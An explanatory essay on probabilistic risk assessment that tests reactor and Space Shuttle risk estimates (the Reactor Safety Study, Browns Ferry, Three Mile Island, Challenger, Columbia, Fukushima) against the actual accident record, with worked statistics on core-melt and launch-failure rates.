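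A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany had revealed that the entire emergency shutdown system did not work. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go undetected for about two weeks on average, so the system would fail in roughly 6 of every 100,000 emergencies, four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. One event is weak evidence, but it suggests that the study's estimate of shutdown failure was more accurate than its method gave reason to expect.

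### The Browns Ferry fire

A much more serious common-cause failure happened on 22 March 1975, while the team was revising its draft, when a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, as Bartel recounts. Equipment designed to be independent failed together. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low. Their only remaining source of water was a small pump meant for another purpose. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

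Lewis and colleagues concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had not predicted the Browns Ferry fire, because a reader would not have learned from it that fire was an important cause of accidents. The final version did include a late appendix on Browns Ferry, which put the chance that such a fire would lead to a core melt at 1 in 300. To get this figure, the analysts treated the failure of the last four valves as a random event that could have happened at any moment, and calculated a 63 per cent chance that it would have happened sooner than it did. But the valves shared a supply of compressed air, which ran out because the operators had used the valves so often. Lewis's panel pointed out that by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

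The estimated risk from fires depends heavily on the 1 in 300 chance that a fire leads to a melt. The largest American reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years by 1978, with one fire of this kind. At one fire in 300 reactor-years and one melt in 300 fires, fires would cause one melt in 90,000 reactor-years, about a fifth of the study's total rate for all causes. If the true chance of a melt was 1 in 30, the rate from fires alone would be about twice that total.

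Engineers working without probabilities had anticipated this danger, and design rules required the cables of backup systems to run separately so that a fire in one tray could not disable them all. The builders of Browns Ferry had broken those rules. Neither a written rule nor a tree based on a plant's drawings protects against a plant that differs from them. The team did check whether selected safety components met their specifications, and adjusted the failure rates of those that did not. The fire also showed that the trees could overstate risk, because they made almost no allowance for improvisation, and the people on site had saved the reactor by improvising well.

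### What the Lewis panel concluded

The panel could not say whether the study's figure of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because it found errors in both directions. Poor treatment of common causes and missing accident paths would make the figure too low, while cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation and the neglect of human resourcefulness would make it too high. Lewis and colleagues were certain only that the study's error range was too narrow, and could not say by how much. One reason was that the study team had applied results from two plants to a hundred. At Peach Bottom, one of the two, an automatic pump shut-off had cut the calculated risk of one type of accident tenfold, but many other reactors lacked this feature.

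They defended the use of expert opinion for individual steps against common criticisms, noting that racecourse odds, which are also opinions, match the results closely over many races. They made an exception for events that nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. But they were unimpressed by the team's evidence that fault trees predict well. It was a chart of 50 cases in which observed failure rates came within a factor of four of the predicted ones, but the successes were simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure depends on a single part.

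They also called the report inscrutable. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and a reader who wanted to check a calculation had to follow it from one appendix to another. Some readers mistook its main numbers, which were medians, for averages. In the skewed distributions the team used, the average is higher than the median. If the factor of five covers the middle 90 per cent of the distribution, an estimate with a median of 1 in 20,000 has an average of about 1 in 12,000. The study therefore lost much of a model's main advantage over an expert's word, which is that others can check it.

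The panel held that no tree can be mathematically complete, but that analysts can try to show that the accident paths they left out add little. In the three years since publication, nobody had found a new path that would double or triple the total, which several members found reassuring. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, doubted that anyone could be confident of a figure far below what experience could confirm. Even at a rate of 1 meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, there would be a 74 per cent chance of 300 reactor-years without one, so experience could not rule out that rate.

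Even so, the panel called the method sound and told the NRC to use it more. It said that where data were too poor for probabilities, analysts should still draw the trees to map how accidents could develop, and should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify". Where they could justify only an upper and a lower limit, they should give those instead of a single number. This advice separates a model's structure from its numbers, and there was already evidence that the structure was useful. The team had traced the largest contribution to the core-melt risk at Surry to a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. By 1978 the reactors with this weakness had dealt with it, which was a benefit whether or not the core-melt figure was right.

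The panel also complained that the NRC had not acted on the study's most useful results. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances, such as a loss of grid power, that force a reactor to shut down) contributed heavily to the risk, but the agency gave them too little attention in its research and regulation.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary. It warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute figures but credited the work with important insights. Newspapers reported that the agency had disowned the study. Tom Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff", according to the agency's historian.

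### Three Mile Island as a test

On 28 March 1979 a pump failure interrupted the flow of water that carried heat away from Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel still gave off heat. Backup pumps did not deliver water because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. An ambiguous signal in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. While coolant escaped through the valve, they switched off pumps that the core needed, and part of the fuel melted. The containment kept the public from receiving any significant dose of radiation.

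The accident began as a transient, became a small leak and grew worse through human error. Six months earlier, the Lewis panel had described all three dangers as neglected, so the match is hard to dismiss as hindsight. Trees had ranked these dangers better than the engineers' older list of credible accidents had. Most safety work had concentrated on the leading example from that list, the sudden break of a large pipe. Bartel explains why protection against a large break does not automatically cover a small leak. A large break lets the pressure fall, so low-pressure pumps can flood the core, but a small leak leaves the pressure high, and the operators need different pumps.

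The details matched less well. The team had analysed Surry, whose steam generators differed from those at Three Mile Island, so the two plants' accident sequences are not directly comparable. The team's trees for Surry contained no path in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps that they needed. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequence. This is defensible if "small leak followed by loss of cooling" counts as one sequence, but much less so if a sequence includes why cooling was lost, which a plant manager would have needed to know to prevent the accident.

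The study did better on consequences than on causes, since the team had expected the usual core melt to do little harm outside the plant. If the chance of a melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor each year, the chance of at least one in 300 reactor-years was about 1.5 per cent. At the pessimistic end of the team's range, 1 in 4,000, it was about 7 per cent. The accident therefore fits the panel's complaint that the range was too narrow, but a single event cannot establish the true rate. The later record of reactor accidents is a better test.

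The commissions that investigated Three Mile Island called for more risk assessment, which the NRC had just played down, and the method returned to favour. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was describing it as important for licensing, judging new designs, and deciding what to inspect and research. The NRC was slower to act on particular findings. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all alternating-current power, from both the grid and the plant's own generators, as another important route to a meltdown, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

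## Space Shuttle risk estimates and what the flights showed, 1963–2014

### Why NASA gave up on probabilities

NASA turned against risk models before the Reactor Safety Study began. During the Apollo programme, its analysts put the chance of a successful moon mission at less than 5 per cent. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the agency's administrator thought such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo crews then landed on six of their seven attempts. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, at least six successes in seven attempts would occur about once in 10 million programmes.

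According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon's *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (2001), the study went wrong because the analysts had entered a deliberately high failure rate for each subsystem instead of their best estimate. The effect of such caution compounds across subsystems. A mission that depends on 20 systems, each 99 per cent reliable, succeeds 82 per cent of the time, but an analyst who cautiously enters 90 per cent for each system gets 12 per cent. NASA dropped the method, even though the fault lay in the inputs. Its chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress in 1986 that the results had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*.

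For the Space Shuttle, the reusable craft that first flew in 1981, NASA relied on engineering judgement and lists, a strictly structured form of expert narrative that used no probabilities. For each part, engineers listed how it could fail and the worst possible effect. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure alone could destroy the Shuttle, and "1R" if a backup would have to fail too. NASA policy barred flights with such parts aboard, so engineers wrote a rationale for keeping each one, and managers waived the rule.

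In the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), a committee of outside engineers criticised the system because NASA formally treated all Criticality 1 and 1R parts as equally important, though some were far more likely to fail than others. The committee also found that the rationales were biased towards showing that the design was safe, and sometimes left out significant evidence against it. An appendix to the report gives rough probabilities for several ways a booster could fail, and the riskiest of them had only the lower 1R rating.

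A list without numbers also gave no way to calculate the total risk. The 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* calculates the risk from 1,232 parts of the Shuttle *Discovery*, any of which could end a mission by breaking. Even if each had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail was 1.2 per cent per flight, or about 1 in 82.

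### From 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000

NASA could not entirely avoid numerical risk estimates, because it planned to launch space probes with plutonium power supplies from the Shuttle and the White House wanted to know the odds of a nuclear accident before approving the launches. Much of the argument over those odds concerned the two solid-fuel boosters that helped lift the Shuttle off the pad.

The first study, by the consultancy J. H. Wiggins, found that comparable boosters had failed in about 1 of every 40 launches. Jones reports that NASA set this record aside and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. In 1983 Robert Weatherwax reviewed the question for the US Air Force, using the records of military and NASA rockets, and expected a booster to fail once in 35 Shuttle flights. His report described the more optimistic figures as having "no quantitative justification at all",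 according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*. A federal nuclear safety panel, whose analysts used the records of 1,903 launches, settled on 1 in 1,000.

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one Shuttle. Silveira had called 1 in 100,000 a "design objective", which he said NASA reached by engineering judgement, so managers had apparently treated a target as an estimate.

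| Estimate | Chance of failure per flight | What it rested on | Chance of at least one failure in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | Design objective and engineering judgement | 0.025% |
| Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Rates that NASA chose to assume | 0.25–2.5% |
| Nuclear safety panel (boosters) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,903 launches, with credit for improvements | 2.5% |
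| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 | Experience with the hardware | 22% |
| Weatherwax (boosters) | 1 in 35 | Failure records of earlier solid rockets | 52% |

One accident was weak evidence about the Reactor Safety Study, but the Shuttle managers' and engineers' estimates were so far apart that one accident could distinguish between them. A first loss on the 25th flight was almost 800 times as likely at the engineers' rate as at the managers'. It was less than twice as likely at Weatherwax's rate as at the engineers', so it does little to show which of those two was closer to the true risk.

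Analysts who used the records of past rockets still had to judge how much better the Shuttle's boosters were. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that just under 1 in 100 was possible with special care. Because each Shuttle had two boosters, even that last rate meant a booster failure in about 1 of 50 flights. The nuclear panel's estimate was far lower. Silveira's complaint that the historical rate ignored progress was reasonable in principle, but it could not justify assuming a thousandfold improvement or more.

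Engineers also disagreed with one another. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the Shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines, put the probability of engine failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300, their managers at 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. No engine destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of such a record would be about 64 per cent at the Marshall engineers' rate and nearly 100 per cent at the managers'. NASA's 2009 risk model put the probability of catastrophic engine failure at 1 in 652. If that is right, the Marshall engineers were wrong by a factor of two and the managers by a factor of 150, although the engines had changed in the meantime.

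### The O-ring warning

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' sections, and hot gas had eroded the rings on several flights. The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was far colder than for any earlier flight, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' maker, feared that the cold would stop the rings from sealing. They said so in a three-hour teleconference with NASA the night before the launch, but their managers overruled them. Jones blames the launch rules, which required NASA to have quantitative data, not just an engineer's concern, to cancel a flight.

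The engineers showed a plot of O-ring damage against temperature, but it included only flights with damage, which had occurred on warm days as well as cool ones. Including the flights without damage shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. All four earlier flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, worked out what a simple model would have told NASA that night. They used logistic regression, which relates the probability of damage *p* to the temperature *t* by

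ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + bt

and chooses *a* and *b* to fit the earlier flights. Damage to one ring was not enough to destroy the Shuttle, because each joint had a backup ring, so they also estimated the chance that damage would lead to the failure of the whole joint. At 31°F, the temperature at launch, they put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 per cent or more. Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut it to about 2 per cent.

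They knew by then which joint had failed and that temperature mattered. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, so they had to extend the curve 22 degrees beyond its data, and the 13 per cent estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Such an error would hardly have affected the decision, because even an estimate ten times lower would still have been more than a thousand times the managers' figure and above the engineers' usual estimate of 1 in 100.

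NASA's officials had their own model, which predicted erosion from the heat of the gas using a formula that engineers had fitted to data on a similar material. Feynman pointed out that actual erosion was sometimes twice what the formula gave, and that nobody could predict the strength of the gas jet. Officials also argued that they had a "safety factor of three" because the worst erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He compared the erosion to a crack a third of the way through a new bridge's beam, which would be a failure of the design and not evidence of a safety factor.

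*Challenger* is therefore weak evidence for preferring numerical estimates to expert judgement. The engineers' spoken warning was right, while the calculations available that night favoured launching. A complete table of past flights would have supported the engineers without any model. Dalal and colleagues' model adds an estimate of how large the danger was, which managers needed to weigh against the consequences of a delay.

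### The heat-tile study

After the accident NASA reviewed its lists, and the number of critical items rose from 2,369 to 4,686. The longer lists made it even harder to see which items mattered. The agency then paid for trial risk models of two Shuttle systems. The analysts found that a few items accounted for most of the risk, and that the lists had missed several important ways the systems could fail. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, parts rated less serious than Criticality 1 could contribute as much as 30 per cent of the risk.

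In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck completed a study of the black tiles that protected the Shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry. They attributed about a tenth of the risk of losing a Shuttle to these tiles, and 85 per cent of that risk to just 15 per cent of the tiles. The average tile in this group was therefore about 32 times as dangerous as the average tile outside it. Inspectors could use these estimates to decide which tiles to check first.

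Only two tiles had come off in flight by then. One had a weak bond, and the other was knocked off by debris, probably a piece of insulation from the Shuttle's external fuel tank. Protecting the tiles therefore meant keeping the insulation on the tank, but the Kennedy Space Center was responsible for the tiles and Marshall for the tank. Paté-Cornell and Dillon wrote in 2001 that the two centres still managed the tiles and the tank separately. They also noted that NASA's new risk software treated accident sequences as independent and did not properly account for common causes of failure.

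In January 2003, during the launch of the Shuttle *Columbia*, foam from the tank punctured a carbon panel on the leading edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole on re-entry and destroyed the craft, killing another crew of seven. The tile study had not covered the carbon panels. As with the Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island, the analysts had identified the right kind of danger but had not described the accident that happened. Better control of the foam would still have protected the tiles and the panels.

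### What the flights showed

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest model and thirty years of flight experience to calculate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at different points in its history. The calculated risk of losing the first flight was about 1 in 12. The risk did not fall much over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than on the first flight.

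The risk could also rise. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes how NASA, to comply with a government directive, stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam. More debris then hit the Shuttle, and the calculated risk rose by about 80 per cent.

NASA's earlier models had given much lower figures. The first comprehensive one, in 1995, put the risk at 1 in 131, with a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. A limited update in 1998 put it at 1 in 234. The curve that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the Shuttle's history gives a risk of about 1 in 27 for 1995, five times the estimate made that year and well above its range. The estimate was low partly because the 1995 team, short of money, left out some dangers, including micrometeoroids striking anything except the tiles. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic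 Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, attributes 31 per cent of the total risk to micrometeoroids and orbiting debris, the largest single danger.

In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding attribute much of the optimism to the neglect of human causes. They reviewed more than fifty failures of rockets, spacecraft and similar systems and found that most resulted from things people had done or failed to do, such as skipping a test of the whole system. In their alternative method, experts score a project on a dozen such causes. The method gave a failure probability of 4.5 per cent for one version of the Titan IV rocket, whose actual failure rate was 6.7 per cent. But they tested it on a programme that had already ended, and the scores for individual causes matched the record much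 less well than the total did.

If the hindsight estimates of 1 in 10 or 1 in 12 were right, NASA should have expected at least two losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, and the chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been only 8 to 12 per cent. NASA may have been lucky, or the analysts may have set the early risk too high because they knew which dangers had proved deadly. The flights after 1995 are consistent with the estimate of 1 in 131. At that risk, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the roughly 60 missions that followed was 37 per cent, and NASA lost one.

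The record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, supports Hamlin and colleagues' 2009 estimate of 1 in 85 less than it seems to, although they thought the two agreed closely. Both accidents had already shaped the model, and the estimate was for the improved Shuttle of 2009, while the record covers every earlier version. If the first flights were seven times as dangerous, the two numbers should not match.

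### A multiplier for what the model leaves out

Benjamin and colleagues turned this history into a correction for completeness uncertainty, the doubt about pathways that a model omits. They also wanted to cover dangers that engineers knew about but had badly underestimated. Their multiplier *K* is:

K = total risk ÷ risk from known and properly understood causes

To find it for the Shuttle, they took Hamlin's model and lowered the probabilities of booster failure and debris strikes to their modern values, as if neither accident had happened. Just before *Challenger*, the total risk in the original model was about five times the risk that remained after these reductions. For ordinary rockets, which failed often enough to calculate a failure rate, they compared the rates early and late in each programme.

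| System | Multiplier | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rocket | About 1 | Built from an earlier rocket, Thor, after replacing its unreliable parts |
| Atlas rocket | 3 | Moderately strong time pressure |
| Space Shuttle | 5 | New technology, with schedule and cost competing with safety |
| Soyuz rocket family | 10 | Extreme time pressure early in the Cold War |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Reactor Safety Study against later accidents |

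Suppose engineers calculate that a new crewed rocket has a 1 in 500 chance of killing its crew on the first flight, and the space agency will accept 1 in 150. The project uses new technology, is under significant time pressure and gives cost at least as much weight as safety. For such projects Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin of about four times the known risk, so *K* is 5:

5 × 1/500 = 1/100

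The rocket fails the test and would need a calculated risk of 1 in 750 or lower to pass. But if a reviewer decides that the managers put safety first and listen to their staff, the suggested margin drops to twice the calculated risk. Adding that margin to the calculated risk of 1 in 500 gives a total of 3 in 500, or 1 in 167, and the rocket passes. The decision therefore depends on the reviewer's opinion of the managers, a form of expert narrative that enters the calculation as a multiplier.

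The reactor figure shows that such a factor can rest on little evidence. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with melted fuel, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is 1 in 5,000, four times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. The first two happened within 4,000 reactor-years, and counting only those gives a factor of 10. Because there were only three events, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run factor runs from about 1 to 12. The comparison also includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design, although the study had examined two American plants.

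NASA's outside safety advisers warned in 2014 that the agency's next moon rocket could be much riskier on its early flights than the calculations showed. Shortly before that rocket was due to carry its first crew, on the Artemis II mission in 2026, the mission's management chair, John Honeycutt, avoided giving a probability because there was so little data, as *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* reported. According to Scientific American, he said that only about half of new rockets succeed, but that he thought Artemis II was in a much better position.

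Most of the data behind the multiplier come from spaceflight, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, and faults in rockets show up unusually quickly. The total risk halved after about 40 flights in each programme they studied, because engineers fixed each fault once it had caused a failure. Engineers don't get that chance with a technology that runs for decades between accidents. The multiplier also compares the total risk with what a detailed assessment would have found at the time, and the assessments NASA had before *Challenger* were much worse than that. Multiplying Wiggins's 1 in 1,000 by five gives 1 in 200, which is still only about a twentieth of Hamlin's figure.

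Using a ratio also implies that unknown risks shrink whenever known ones do. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that after the *Columbia* accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same pictures could reveal damage from micrometeoroids. They accept that a narrower fix would not also reduce unknown risks. For instance, adding a third emergency pump in the same basement as the others would shrink the multiplier's allowance for unknown risks a hundredfold, although one flood could still stop all three.

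## Reactor risk estimates against the accident record, 1980–2026

### Eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years

When the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there was little experience to check it against. By the end of 2012 the world's power reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, enough for a rough test. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, used this record to check the risk figures quoted for reactors that India was buying or planning to buy.

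The figures were core damage frequencies, meaning the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the nuclear fuel. The French company Areva estimated one such accident per 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR design, and the American company Westinghouse estimated one per 2 million for its AP1000. Officials at India's state nuclear company estimated one per 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

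Raju counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), three were at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011), and the others were at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989). That is one accident in about 1,900 reactor-years.

To see whether bad luck could explain the gap, suppose that every reactor has the same small chance λ of an accident each year and that accidents are independent. In *T* reactor-years the expected number of accidents is λ*T*. At 1 in a million, that is 15,247 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.015. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance of seeing exactly *n* accidents:

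P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) ÷ n!

With 0.015 accidents expected, the chance of none is 98.5 per cent, of one 1.5 per cent, and of two about 0.01 per cent. The table applies the same formula to several possible rates.

| True rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of 4 or more | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,900 | 8 | 96% | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 7% | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.76 | 0.8% | 1 in 700,000 |
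| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 1 in 450 million | 1 in 14 billion billion |

One tsunami caused all three Fukushima accidents, so they were not independent. Raju counted them separately because each reactor also adds to the total operating time, but repeated the calculation with Fukushima as a single accident. Raju's own method, which was Bayesian, started by treating all accident rates as equally likely and then calculated how probable the makers' figures were given the accidents. For the AP1000, with Fukushima counted once, that probability was 3 in 10 billion billion. Raju warned against reading such numbers as precise, because even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assumptions behind the calculation are badly wrong matters far more than the calculated probability.

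The accident count is open to dispute. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) included only four core melts in power reactors and counted Fukushima as one. They left out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald but included a 1967 accident in Scotland that Raju did not. Their rate is 1 in 3,700, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 13,500. Even this stricter count rules out 1 in a million as the average for past reactors, though it is much weaker evidence against 1 in 10,000.

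Critics of nuclear power have also misread the record. In June 2011 a French engineer and an economist wrote in a newspaper that the risk of a nuclear accident in Europe over the next 30 years was more than 100 per cent. They divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years and multiplied by 143 reactors and 30 years, which gives 1.2. That figure is the expected number of accidents, which the Poisson formula converts into a 70 per cent chance of at least one.

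### The regulator's reply

In 2013 George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner, started a project to answer two complaints critics had made since the Fukushima accident: that PRAs gave accident rates far below the actual worldwide rate, and that they had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. The project produced the 2016 guide by Siu and colleagues. Their main objection to calculations like Raju's is that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as identical and unchanging.

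Estimated risk varies widely even among American reactors. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 of them, ranging from 0.000004 to 0.0001 core-damage accidents per reactor per year, with a median of about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Plants have different numbers of emergency generators, for example, and face different floods and earthquakes. Operators have also made many changes since the early accidents, some because of PRAs.

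American reactors are more alike, but counting only them leaves very little data. They had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues calculate that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year, an eightyfold range. The American models' estimates fall well within it. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been about 17 per cent.

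This is a good reason not to apply the world rate to any particular plant, but it does not fully exempt the models from comparison with the accident record. Rose and Sweeting explain that, even if reactors differ, the expected number of accidents across all of them is the sum of the expected numbers for each, and the actual total follows a Poisson distribution if the accidents are independent. Someone could therefore add up the models' estimates at the time for each reactor in each year and compare the sum with the number of accidents. Neither Raju nor Siu and colleagues did this.

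A cruder comparison assumes that reactors worldwide averaged a risk of 1 in 20,000, like the median American plant. The chance of four or more accidents by 2012 would then have been under 1 per cent. Either many reactors were more dangerous than that plant, or the American models underestimate the risk, or both. Chernobyl had a very different design, so the first explanation must account for some of the gap, but the record cannot show how much. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap should prompt modellers to re-examine their methods.

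### Old reactors and new designs

Raju's argument depends even more on how much safer reactors have become, because it compares the makers' figures for new designs with accidents in old ones. To match those figures, a new reactor would have to be between 700 and 5,000 times safer than the average reactor in Raju's count.

Raju tried to address this by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience. The makers' figures still looked very unlikely, and the one for the AP1000 had a probability of about 1 in a trillion. But Raju had assumed that safety could have improved at most fifty-fold since the first commercial reactors. That assumption rules out most of the improvement the makers claim, regardless of the accident data.

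Other models of the same history give very different estimates. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012), Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used a list of ten core melts that included experimental reactors. Assuming a constant rate, they estimated 1 in 1,500. When they let the rate change steadily over time, it halved about every six years and had reached 1 in 31,000 by 2011, close to the figures from PRAs. A model that gave recent accidents more weight put the rate at 1 in 23,000 before Fukushima and 1 in 500 after it.

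The choice of model changes the estimate for 2011 by a factor of 60, and we have little independent evidence for choosing between the models. Rose and Sweeting looked for evidence of learning in a longer list of 99 accidents, most less serious than a meltdown, and found that the accident rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. That is much slower than halving every six years. However, this trend may not apply to meltdowns, and public lists of minor accidents are incomplete.

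The record therefore rules out a rate of 1 in a million for the reactors that have actually run. It does not show that the new designs are as dangerous as the old ones, but it does not support the makers' figures either. Even if a hundred new reactors ran for 60 years without an accident, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that their accident rate was below about 1 in 2,000. If some 440 reactors had run without another accident from the end of Raju's count until mid-2026, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 1 in 2,700.

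One of Raju's two indirect reasons for distrusting the makers is an error by Boeing. The company estimated that the batteries in its new 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 74,000. Raju chose the example because the estimate failed, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

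Reactor suppliers refused to accept liability for accidents in India. At the accident rate claimed for Kudankulam, insuring a reactor up to the legal limit on compensation should have cost about 2,500 rupees (roughly $40) a year. The refusal suggests that the suppliers did not trust such figures enough to rely on them. But they may also have feared that a future government would ignore the limit, since the Fukushima accident may have cost hundreds of times the limit.

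### Comparing two runs of one model

The NRC often needs to know how much a proposed change to a plant would alter its risk. Analysts run the plant's model with and without the change and subtract one core damage frequency from the other. Siu and colleagues consider this difference less sensitive than the total frequency to many of the model's uncertainties, because both runs contain the same errors.

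Suppose an operator wants permission to take an emergency generator out of service for two weeks at a time instead of three days. The model gives 50 accidents per million reactor-years before the change and 50.6 after it. The increase of 0.6 is below the NRC's threshold for a small change, which is 1 per million. If the analysts have overlooked a type of fire that adds 30 accidents per million whether or not the generator works, the true totals are 80 and 80.6, so the model's totals are far too low but the increase is still 0.6.

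Other errors do not cancel. If the plant loses grid power ten times as often as modeled, it will need the missing generator ten times as often, and the true increase is about 6 per million. The method therefore works well only when the dangers left out of the model have little to do with the equipment being changed. NRC staff consider the difference along with safety margins and whether the plant keeps several independent layers of protection.

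PRA findings have led to changes at plants. They prompted the station blackout rule of 1988, which requires each plant to be able to cool its core for a set time without alternating-current power. A French study found that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as likely during shutdown as at full power, and regulators elsewhere began to examine shutdowns too. The NRC also dropped or loosened requirements for controlling explosive gases in some types of containment building after PRAs showed that the required measures would not work in the accidents that mattered most.

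It is harder to say how much safer these changes made the plants. According to the operators' own studies, the chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States fell from about 1 in 100 a year in the mid-1990s to about 1 in 200 in the 2010s. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to improvements at the plants and partly to changes in the models.

### What the models left out at Fukushima

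On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators. Raju points out that if each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. But the same tsunami caused all 12 failures. The complete loss of power, which was the danger behind the American blackout rule, led to meltdowns in three reactors.

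The plant's models could not have predicted it. According to the US National Academies, the PRAs for Japanese plants covered only internal events, such as equipment failures, and treated each reactor separately except for shared systems. A core damage frequency from such a model excludes the risk from tsunamis, however carefully analysts calculated it. This completeness uncertainty was avoidable, because engineers already knew that floods could threaten reactors. In 1999 a storm cut off power to the Blayais plant in France and then flooded it.

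Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016), in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake*, examined what the Fukushima accident meant for risk models in general. They write that before the accident modellers had tended to discount external floods, and many had concentrated on internal events. Even a model that included the tsunami would probably have missed much of what followed.

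Events at one reactor disrupted work at another. Trucks carrying generators began to arrive about six hours after the blackout, but workers did not get power to a system in Unit 2 until the next afternoon. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the equipment and its connections. The plant's emergency procedures had assumed that an accident would affect only one reactor and that batteries and communications would still work.

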